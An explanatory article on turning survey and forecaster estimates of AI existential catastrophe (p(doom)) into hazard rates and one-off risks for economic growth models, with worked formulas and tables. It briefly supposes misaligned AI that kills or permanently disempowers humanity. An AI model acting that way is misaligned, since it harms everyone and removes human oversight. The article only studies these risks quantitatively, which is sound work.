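# Turning Expert and Forecaster Estimates of AI Catastrophe into Hazard Rates for Economic Models

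## The probabilities people state and the risk terms models need

Some economists treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that could raise economic growth far above its historical rate but could also lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A small group of growth models compares these effects to calculate how much risk the extra growth would justify. These models need the risk expressed as either a probability per year or a one-time probability.

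Nobody can measure the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe, because one has never happened. The available figures are opinions from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and the personal estimates that people in the field call "p(doom)". Turning an opinion into a model parameter takes several steps, and the choices made along the way can reverse the model's recommendation.

### What the models compare

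In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, considers a planner choosing between two futures. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year, roughly the American record of the past 150 years. With AI, it grows by perhaps 10% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies. The planner adds up people's wellbeing in each future, weighting each year by the chance that humanity is still alive, and picks the larger total. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner make the same comparison for transformative AI, defined as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and 5% to 40% with one.

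The answer can depend on small differences in the risk. In one of Jones's calibrations, raising the risk from 1% to 2% a year cuts the optimal time to use the AI from forty years to zero. Jones says he made up both risk values.

Most of these comparisons also assume something about the future without AI. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observe that much of the literature treats a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If existing technologies already threaten humanity, both futures carry risk, and the planner should care about how much risk the AI adds or removes. Natural hazards matter much less, since the paper's 2024 version cites an estimate that the risk from them is below one in 870,000 per year.

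### Five terms for risk

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) picture in *Existential Risk and Growth* as the area under a curve of the hazard rate against time. The survival probability, S = exp(−H), is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by the end of the period. The cumulative probability, P = 1 − S, is the chance that it happens during the period, and is usually what people mean when they give a percentage "by 2100".

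A one-off risk, δ, is the probability of catastrophe at a single moment, such as the day a company first puts an AI system to use, so it has no time dimension.

To illustrate how these terms relate, suppose a technology carries a hazard rate of 2% a year for ten years and 0.5% a year for the following twenty. The cumulative hazard is 0.20 after ten years and 0.30 after thirty. The survival probability is then about 82% at year ten and 74% at year thirty, so the cumulative probability of catastrophe over the thirty years is about 26%. This is less than 30% because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then. A one-off risk of 26% on the first day would give the same thirty-year probability, but a catastrophe that day would eliminate all thirty years, whereas under the yearly hazard humanity would have some of those years first.

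Published models don't use consistent symbols for these quantities. Jones writes δ for a yearly risk in one model and for a one-time risk in the next. Growiec and Prettner use M for the survival probability in one paper and for the yearly extinction risk in another. Anyone who reuses a parameter value has to check its units.

### Wellbeing, weighted by survival

The models add up wellbeing over time with an integral of this form:

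W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t, and u(c) is the wellbeing that this consumption yields. The discount rate ρ reduces the weight of later years, and S(t) is the probability that humanity survives to time t. Wellbeing after extinction counts as zero. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, has a version in which the survival term equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. Averaging that term over the possible dates of extinction gives S(t).

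With a one-off risk, the survival term drops to 1 − δ at the start and stays there. The planner uses the AI if (1 − δ) times the welfare of the successful AI future exceeds the welfare of the future without it. The break-even risk is the value of δ at which the two are equal.

A constant hazard rate works differently. The survival probability becomes e^(−ht), and multiplying it by the discount factor gives

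e^(−ρt) · e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ+h)t)

so a constant hazard of 1% a year has exactly the effect of adding one percentage point to the discount rate. Suppose wellbeing stays at today's level for ever. With ρ at 1% and no hazard, the future is worth 100 years of today's wellbeing, because the integral comes to u/ρ. A hazard of 1% a year cuts that to 50. With ρ at 3%, the same hazard takes the total from about 33 to 25, a loss of a quarter instead of a half. How much damage a given hazard does therefore depends on how much the planner cared about the distant future to begin with.

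Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive the equivalence while treating extinction separately from ordinary death. For a purely selfish person, the yearly chances of ordinary death and of extinction both enter the discount rate, and the person has no reason to distinguish them. For a family line whose births replace its deaths, ordinary mortality cancels out and only the extinction hazard, h, remains. The discount rate then equals h if there is no other source of impatience.

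Their paradox follows from the same algebra. A higher hazard makes people discount the future more, so protecting it is worth less. In the constant-wellbeing example with ρ at 1%, cutting the hazard by 0.01 percentage points is worth about 0.83 years of today's wellbeing when the hazard starts at 0.1%, but only 0.25 years when it starts at 1%.

The shortcut holds only if the hazard h is constant. A constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually, with an expected wait of 1/h, or 100 years at 1% a year. Few people who state a p(doom) of 10% believe that catastrophe is eventually certain. Growiec and Prettner note that economists' discount rates may already reflect fear of extinction, among other motives, in which case adding h would count the risk twice and overstate it.

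### Why risk aversion limits the worth of growth

Extra consumption does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The parameter γ, risk aversion, sets how quickly the benefit fades as consumption rises. Jones uses the standard form

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

with a logarithm replacing the last term when γ equals 1. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. When γ is above 1, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so wellbeing can never rise past ū.

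Jones sets ū from the value Americans place on staying alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. Setting today's consumption to 1 and today's wellbeing to 6 gives the following values.

| Consumption | Wellbeing, γ = 1 | Wellbeing, γ = 2 | Wellbeing, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
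| Ten times today's | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7 | 6.5 |

At γ = 2, a life of infinite wealth is worth only a sixth more than an ordinary American life today. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity", the imagined point at which growth becomes infinite. The table shows why, since a tenfold rise in consumption already brings nine-tenths of the possible gain.

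The ceiling also limits the risk worth taking. Suppose people must choose between today's consumption forever and a gamble that brings either infinite consumption or extinction. At γ = 2, the gamble breaks even when (1 − δ) × 7 = 6, so the break-even extinction risk, δ, is about 14%. At γ = 3, it is about 8%. At γ = 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable, which Jones finds unappealing. Allowing for ordinary growth without AI lowers the first two figures, since people would then move towards the ceiling anyway.

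This limit does not apply to gains in life expectancy. If AI also brings medical advances, much larger risks can become worth taking, because the mortality rate and the extinction hazard add together in the exponent, so a fall in one directly offsets a rise in the other. This result assumes that the planner considers the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction equally bad, and Jones concedes that many people do not.

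Growiec and Prettner report that most empirical estimates of γ lie above 1, and they prefer values in that range. But they caution that these estimates come from how individuals handle money and spread their consumption over time, and that it is not obvious the same number describes how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

### Four gaps

A stated probability can fail to match h or δ in four ways. One is that it may refer to a different event. The integral sets wellbeing to zero after the catastrophe, which fits extinction, but many stated probabilities cover more than extinction. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh summarises asked about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and people who live on under the control of machines may still have wellbeing above zero.

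A hazard rate is a chance per year, so a modeller can convert a stated percentage into one only if the percentage comes with a date. The conversion uses a short formula, but the modeller must also assume how the risk spreads over the years.

The condition matters as much, and people often don't state it. Growiec and Prettner say p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century, and they write p(doom|TAI) for the probability once transformative AI has arrived. The lecture published by the Australian Treasury uses plain p(doom) for the conditional risk. The two probabilities can differ widely. Two of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative sets of assumptions give a p(doom) of about 20%. In one, transformative AI is certain to arrive, so the conditional risk is also about 20%. In the other, it has only an even chance of arriving, and the conditional risk is 37.5%.

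Finally, modellers must choose whose estimate to use. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will kill everyone. Their list gives 0.38% for superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts on mostly short-range questions. Modellers do not always adopt the figures they cite. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reports survey medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but sets the baseline one-off risk at 1% over roughly the next decade, a deliberately conservative choice.

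A single well-known figure shows how far these gaps can carry a model. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six, with AI contributing around ten percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite the same estimate as a probability of human extinction by 2100, which changes both the event and the period. Take the 10% at face value, hold wellbeing constant within each future, and set ρ at 3%:

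- Spread evenly over a century and continued at the same rate afterwards, it gives a hazard of about 0.105% a year, which lowers the value of the AI future by 3%.
- Taken as a single gamble today, it gives δ = 10% and lowers that value by 10%.
- Suppose Ord's figure allows for an even chance that advanced AI never arrives this century. The risk of using the AI once it exists is then δ = 20%, and the loss is 20%.
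- A modeller who mistakes the century for a decade, and lets the risk recur in every decade after that, gets a hazard of about 1.05% a year and a loss of 26%.

At γ = 2, the break-even risk is 14%, so using the AI is worthwhile under the first two readings but not under the last two.

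## Which event the probability refers to

In Jones's one-off model, δ is the chance that "every human dies". Most estimates an economist might use for δ cover a broader event.

Many estimates include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them, for instance because AI systems run the economy and nobody can switch them off. Other estimates concern a catastrophe that kills at least a stated share of humanity, after which the survivors might rebuild. Forecasting tournaments use this kind of threshold alongside extinction.

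Public statements about AI risk differ in which of these events they refer to. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate that clearly concerns extinction. The same month, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Chivers's headline mentions extinction, but people could irreversibly lose control of AI and survive, so only the first statement describes the event in Jones's model.

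### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Jones and Leigh both draw on the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the team emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). They offered respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague, so that it would not mainly attract people who already worried about AI.

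Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half received the basic version, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome. A quarter received a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The remaining quarter received the basic version with the words "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, introduced this last version in 2023. The team assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups' answers come from the wording or from chance.

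All respondents also received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
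|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median in the second row is 10%, twice the 5% in the first. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI systems is one of the ways AI advances could cause the catastrophe and so cannot be more probable than all of the ways together. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, found the same ordering. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine, or perhaps some respondents took the loss of control as given and estimated only the probability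 of what would follow. In either case, a modeller who uses the second median instead of the first doubles the risk because of a difference in the question's wording.

The estimates in the last row, by contrast, are surprisingly low. "Extremely bad" is broader than extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the question is conditional on very capable machines arriving, so the answers should be higher. Instead, the median is the same and the mean is much lower. The format may explain this, since respondents had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, whereas someone asked only about extinction does not have to consider other outcomes. Grace and colleagues read the matching medians as a sign that most people who allowed for an "extremely bad" outcome had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. The difference in means weakens that reading somewhat.

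Individual researchers disagree far more than the medians suggest. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome on the scale of extinction at least a 10% chance. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the basic version of the question ran from 0% to 70%. This long upper tail raises the mean to three times the median, so choosing between the mean and the median affects a model more than most differences in question wording do.

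A 15% response rate leaves room for bias, though the 5% median looks fairly robust. Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is slightly at odds with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, a smaller survey in which the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. But familiarity with the field's concepts is different from time spent thinking about the subject, and groups with the same median can differ elsewhere in the distribution.

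It is harder to tell whether people mean the numbers they write. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts doubts that this happened with the researchers. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

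The main weakness for a modeller is that none of the four questions separates extinction from the alternatives. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include any future that amounts to the end of humanity's prospects. It concedes that nobody knows how much of the stated probability refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem to worry more about those.

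### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. In November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark for human experts. Other recent surveys of researchers do not obviously provide a better number. AI Impacts points to a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger but had a response rate of only 4%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, but this opinion about policy does not translate into a value for δ.

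Two 2026 studies put the basic question to other respondents. In one, Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk advises against treating these answers as a second opinion, because the models were probably trained on published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities.

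In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median response moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The audience chose to attend and included few academics, so the result is no substitute for a survey of researchers. It does show that two surveys can define the event the same way and still not be comparable.

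### Adjusting δ for outcomes short of extinction

A modeller who has separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment can combine them into one value of δ. Let W be the total wellbeing in the AI future if nothing goes wrong. Let pᵢ be the probability of bad outcome i, and let ℓᵢ be the share of W that this outcome destroys, so that ℓ equals 1 for extinction. If at most one of the bad outcomes happens, expected wellbeing is

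(1 − Σpᵢ) · W + Σpᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ) · W = (1 − Σpᵢℓᵢ) · W

In a model where extinction is the only danger, expected wellbeing is (1 − δ) · W. The two expressions match when

effective δ = Σpᵢℓᵢ

which is the probability of each outcome times the share of wellbeing it destroys, added up over the outcomes.

Suppose someone puts 4% on extinction and 6% on permanent disempowerment, and believes that disempowered people would have half the wellbeing they would otherwise have had. The effective δ is 4% × 1 + 6% × 0.5 = 7%. This person would answer 10% to a survey with the usual wording and 4% to a question about extinction alone.

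The figure of one half is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The break-even risk is 4.9% in Jones's one-off model with γ at 2, no change in mortality, and yearly growth of 10% with AI and 2% without. The table shows the effective δ for different kinds of life after disempowerment, calculated with Jones's settings and the same probabilities of 4% and 6%.

| Life after disempowerment | Share of wellbeing destroyed | Effective δ |
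|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 2% a year, as it would without AI | 5% | 4.3% |
| Consumption stays at today's level forever | 12% | 4.7% |
| Half the wellbeing of the successful AI future | 50% | 7% |
| No better than being dead | 100% | 10% |
| As far below zero as half the successful future is above it | 150% | 13% |

The planner would use the AI only in the first two rows. The decision changes when disempowerment destroys about 15% of wellbeing. In the last row people would rather be dead, so the effective δ is higher than the total probability of catastrophe. Jones's model allows this because the wellbeing of the living can fall below zero in it.

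The model is little help in choosing between the rows because wellbeing in it depends only on consumption. At γ = 2, losing half the wellbeing of the successful future is equivalent to living forever on about 28% of what Americans consume today, or roughly $11,000 a year. Disempowered people might well be richer than that. If AI systems kept everyone comfortable but gave them no say in anything, the wellbeing formula would show no loss compared with today, though many people would still consider it a disaster. A modeller who agrees with them has to set ℓ by judgement.

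The share of wellbeing destroyed also depends on risk aversion, γ, because it is measured against the successful AI future, and γ affects how good that future is. If consumption stays at today's level forever, people lose 12% of the available wellbeing at γ = 2 but about 45% at γ = 1. A planner with low risk aversion, who accepts more risk of extinction in exchange for growth, also has more reason to regard a stagnant, disempowered future as a serious loss.

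The formula is exact for a one-off risk. With a yearly hazard it is tempting to multiply h by ℓ in the same way, but this overstates the damage. Suppose that wellbeing is otherwise constant, that ρ and the hazard of disempowerment are both 1% a year, and that disempowerment destroys half of wellbeing from the date it happens. The expected loss is

ℓ · h/(ρ + h) = 0.5 × 0.01/0.02 = 25%

Suppose disempowerment has a hazard of 1% a year and permanently halves wellbeing, and the discount rate is 1% a year. The expected loss of discounted wellbeing is then half of 0.01/0.02, or 25%. Halving the hazard and treating the event as extinction gives 0.005/0.015, or 33%. This is too high because any constant hazard of extinction eventually brings expected wellbeing close to zero, whereas disempowerment in this example never removes more than half. A modeller working with yearly hazards should therefore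 scale the loss and leave the hazard unchanged. At a hazard of 0.1% a year the two methods give 4.5% and 4.8%, so the error matters only when the hazard is large relative to the discount rate.

The same arithmetic shows that one answer to a broad survey question can imply different values of the effective δ. Suppose a researcher answers 5% to the basic question, with a fifth of that on extinction and the rest on disempowerment. If disempowerment destroys half of wellbeing, the effective δ is 3%. If it only freezes consumption at today's level, the effective δ at γ = 2 is about 1.5%. If the researcher instead had only extinction in mind, the effective δ is the full 5%, just above Jones's break-even of 4.9%. Applying this calculation to a survey median would also require assuming that the median respondent divides the risk in the same way.

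### Reading p(doom) as the expected share of people killed

Another way to put different catastrophes on one scale is to count deaths. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins with a choice between launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. The launch raises life expectancy when

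(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p(doom) could more generally stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A 20% chance that everyone dies and a separate 30% chance that half of humanity dies would give 20% + 15% = 35%. This is the formula for the effective δ with ℓ set to the share of people killed. A modeller can use it with estimates about catastrophes of different sizes, but it leaves out disempowerment. In the invented case above, the expected share killed is 4%, whatever happens to people in the other 6%.

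How long the survivors live also matters. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. That is right if the survivors go on to live 1,400 years. But if a misaligned system kills half of humanity and leaves the other half with the 40 years they would have had anyway, the highest tolerable chance rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because almost all of the benefit comes from the long lives that follow a successful launch. Expected deaths are enough to measure the harm only if everyone who survives gets the same future.

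By the same logic, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction and the death of 10% of the population as equal, since each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Another reason they are equal for the planner is that population grows at a fixed rate. If a tenth of humanity dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller than it would have been.

Real populations can recover, and allowing for that breaks the equivalence. Suppose a share k of humanity dies, the survivors' wellbeing per person does not change, and the population returns to its former path after T years. If total wellbeing would otherwise have been constant, the share destroyed is

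ℓ = k · (1 − e^(−ρT))

With a tenth of humanity dead, recovery after 50 years and ρ at 1%, this comes to 3.9%, while the loss from a 10% chance of extinction is still 10%. With ρ at 0.1%, the first figure falls to 0.5% and the second stays at 10%. So the more a planner cares about later generations, the more the expected share killed exaggerates a partial catastrophe relative to extinction. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the analysis of future generations to later work.

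Even for people alive today, the equivalence implies that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is acceptable in exchange for 1,400-year lives, then so is a plan that kills 97% of people for certain and gives those lives to the remaining 3%. Most people would find that plan abhorrent, but anyone who gives weight to future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse, because the plan leaves roughly 240 million people who could have descendants and the gamble will probably leave nobody.

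A defender of the gamble can reply that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same, and that a risk everyone shares is fairer than a plan with chosen survivors. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on distinctions that the expected share killed leaves out, so they are also reasons not to use it as the only measure. Bostrom does not offer the 97% threshold as a policy recommendation, and his paper's later models add diminishing returns to longer life and extra weight for people who are worse off. Jones expects that treating extinction as worse than the same expected number of deaths would lower the amount of risk worth taking.

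## From a probability over decades to a rate per year

A modeller who knows which event a probability describes and what period it covers can convert it into a hazard rate with one formula, which assumes that the hazard is constant over that period. Medical researchers use this formula routinely. *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence* (Gidwani and Russell, 2020) explains it to modellers of disease and treatment, who often have to convert the results of a multi-year study into a yearly risk.

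### Deriving the formula

Let q be the chance of catastrophe in any one year. Humanity survives one year with probability 1 − q and T years with probability (1 − q)^T. If P is the cumulative probability over those T years, then (1 − q)^T = 1 − P, and solving for q gives

q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

This suits a model that moves forward one year at a time. The wellbeing integral treats time as continuous, so it needs the hazard rate h instead. To find h, cut each year into n equal slices and give each slice a chance of catastrophe of h/n. The probability of surviving all nT slices is (1 − h/n)^(nT), which approaches e^(−hT) as the slices get shorter. Setting this equal to 1 − P and taking logarithms gives

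e^(−hT) = 1 − P

−hT = ln(1 − P)

h = −ln(1 − P)/T

A 20% probability of catastrophe over ten years implies a hazard h of −ln(0.8)/10, or 2.23% a year. The year-by-year formula gives an annual probability q of 2.21%. The two are related by q = 1 − e^(−h), and q is always lower because a catastrophe early in the year removes the risk for the rest of it.

The formula assumes a constant hazard, as a hypothetical study in Gidwani and Russell's appendix illustrates. Of 100 patients with heart failure, 40 die within four years. If the deaths are spread evenly, those 40 patients live for two years on average, the whole group accumulates 320 patient-years, and the death rate is 40/320, or 12.5% a year. The formula gives 12.8% because a constant hazard produces more deaths in the early years, when more patients are still alive. Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can calculate its rate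 by counting deaths in this way, but the algebra is the same.

The table applies both formulas to typical figures. The first row is the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, and the second matches the survey median for AI researchers.

| Stated probability | Period | Hazard rate, h | Chance per year, q | P divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 78 years (2022 to 2100) | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
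| 5% | 100 years | 0.051% | 0.051% | 0.050% |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.105% | 0.105% | 0.100% |
| 20% | 10 years | 2.23% | 2.21% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10 years | 6.93% | 6.70% | 5.00% |
| 90% | 10 years | 23.0% | 20.6% | 9.00% |

### When simple division is good enough

Dividing P by T always understates the hazard rate. The relative error depends only on P, and for small probabilities it is about half of P. The result is 2.5% too low when P is 5%, 5% too low when P is 10%, and 10% too low when P is 20%. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about what respondents meant by the event.

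Dividing a probability evenly across years causes an error too large to ignore when the probability is 50%. Over ten years, this method gives 5% a year, which compounds to only 40%.

The difference between h and q also matters when the probability is high and the period is short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the months in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass top human experts. It uses an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a 75% chance of catastrophe if this stage runs at full speed and takes 18 months. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, which averages 7.7% a month. Dividing 75% by 18 would give 4.2% a month, which compounds to only 54% over the whole period.

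Gan's benchmark has an average hazard of 92% a year, which implies a 60% chance of catastrophe within a year. A modeller who enters 92% as the yearly probability in a year-by-year model makes the danger far greater than the source intended. Gidwani and Russell warn that published medical statistics often mislabel probabilities as rates. The same mistake is easy to make here, though it has little effect when the rates are small.

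### Matching the model's own period

Some growth models move forward in steps of five, ten or twenty years. For a step of m years, the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−hm) = 1 − (1 − P)^(m/T)

| Original figure | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 100 years | 0.051% | 0.26% | 0.51% | 1.02% |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.105% | 0.53% | 1.05% | 2.09% |
| 20% over 10 years | 2.2% | 10.6% | 20% | 36% |
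| 50% over 10 years | 6.7% | 29.3% | 50% | 75% |

The second row gives 1.05% per decade, close to the 1% that Jones uses as a baseline for roughly the next ten years. The twenty-year values in the last two rows hold only if the same hazard continues for a second decade, which the original figure does not imply.

A modeller who converts the risk to a longer time step has to convert the discount rate too. A rate of 3% a year becomes 34% over a ten-year step and 81% over a twenty-year step. Forgetting this makes the distant future look far more valuable than intended, which makes any risk to it look worse.

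A model with long time steps also doesn't specify when within a step the catastrophe happens. If a twenty-year step has a 75% chance of catastrophe, humanity's expected survival within the step is five years if the catastrophe comes at the start, twenty years if it comes at the end, and 10.8 years if the hazard is constant. If the risk is instead 10% over a century, all three figures for a twenty-year step are between 19.6 and 20 years, so the choice of timing hardly matters.

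The conversion also works in the other direction, from a rate to a probability. The AI Futures Project has proposed, as an example, a cap of 1% a month on the existential risk each leading AI company may impose. Gan calculates that a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%. But the cap applies to each company separately, and hazards from separate sources add up. Five companies each at the cap would produce a cumulative hazard of 0.60 in a year, or a 45% chance of catastrophe.

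### When something else can happen first

The formula allows for only two outcomes, that the catastrophe happens during the period or that it does not. Gidwani and Russell show that it can fail badly when a third outcome is possible. They use a study of 124 patients with severe heart failure who were good candidates for a transplant. After three years, 92 had received a transplant, 23 had died and 9 were still waiting. Converting the transplants and deaths separately into yearly probabilities and running the model for three years gives 23 patients still waiting instead of 9, and 15.5 dead instead of 23.

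The error arises because most of the patients left the waiting list early and so spent little time at risk of dying on it. If all the hazards are constant, the solution is to convert the combined probability first and then divide the resulting hazard in proportion to the outcomes:

h₁ = (P₁/P_all) × (−ln(1 − P_all)/T)

For the transplant patients this gives a death hazard of about 17% a year. The ordinary formula gives 7%.

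For AI, the other outcome might be a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation first. Ord puts the risk at 10% for AI and one in six for all causes. Converting the 10% alone gives an AI hazard of 0.105% a year, while the corrected formula gives 0.109%. The correction is small because the total risk is low, but it would matter to someone who thinks several catastrophes are each likely within a few decades.

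### Probabilities with different dates, or none

Percentages for different periods are hard to compare directly. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, half of Ord's figure for the century to 2120. Both convert to a yearly hazard of 0.105%. An informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks also produced a median estimate of 5%, for extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100. Over those 92 years, the yearly hazard is 0.056%.

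Many p(doom) figures have no date. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the estimates of twelve well-known people, ranging from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They give no period for any of the twelve, and note that many experts do not specify one. A modeller who wants a hazard rate from such a figure has to supply the period, T.

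The result is very sensitive to that choice. The list gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Over different periods, 20% becomes:

| Assumed period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.46% a year |
| 10 years | 2.23% a year |
| 20 years | 1.12% a year |
| 74 years (to 2100) | 0.30% a year |
| 100 years | 0.22% a year |

This can easily decide whether the model recommends using the AI. Return to the simple choice between today's consumption forever and infinite consumption with some risk of extinction, with γ at 2 and ρ at 3%. Wellbeing is 6 without AI and 7 with it. If the hazard continues indefinitely, the two futures are worth the same when

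7/(ρ + h) = 6/ρ

which gives a break-even hazard of ρ/6, or 0.5% a year. A p(doom) of 20% corresponds to exactly this hazard when T is about 45 years. A modeller who assumes a longer period would use the AI, and one who assumes a shorter period would not, even though both started from the same statement.

No default time horizon is neutral. Growiec and Prettner describe "by the end of the century" as the usual meaning of p(doom), which gives that convention some support. But someone who expects transformative AI within a few years probably places most of the risk soon after it arrives, and spreading their figure to 2100 would make the next two decades look much safer than they believe. Others may mean the probability that AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe. A one-off risk fits that meaning better than a constant hazard, which makes catastrophe eventually certain.

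Medical modellers face a milder version of the problem. Gidwani and Russell discuss a figure of 11.5% for new mothers reporting depression, which came from a survey of women who had given birth an average of 125 days earlier. They advise running the model with several times, such as the shortest, average and longest, to see whether the results change. Modellers using an undated p(doom) can likewise report results for a range of periods, perhaps 10, 30 and 74 years. It also helps to state the T at which the recommendation reverses, so that readers who know more about what the speaker meant can judge for themselves.

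### Forecasts for several dates

Some sources give probabilities for more than one date, and these contain information about when the forecasters expect the danger. If P₁ is the probability by year t₁ and P₂ the probability by a later year t₂, the average hazard between the two dates is

h = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)]/(t₂ − t₁)

This is the basic formula applied to the chance of surviving to t₂ given survival to t₁.

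Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses this approach to study whether faster science would bring forward dangerous biotechnology. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, biosecurity experts gave a median probability of 1.22% that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, rising to 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. Clancy converts these forecasts into average risks of 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that. The cumulative probability rises throughout the century, but the yearly risk falls by a factor of seven after 2050. Clancy treats the pattern as weak evidence, partly because it comes from only 14 experts.

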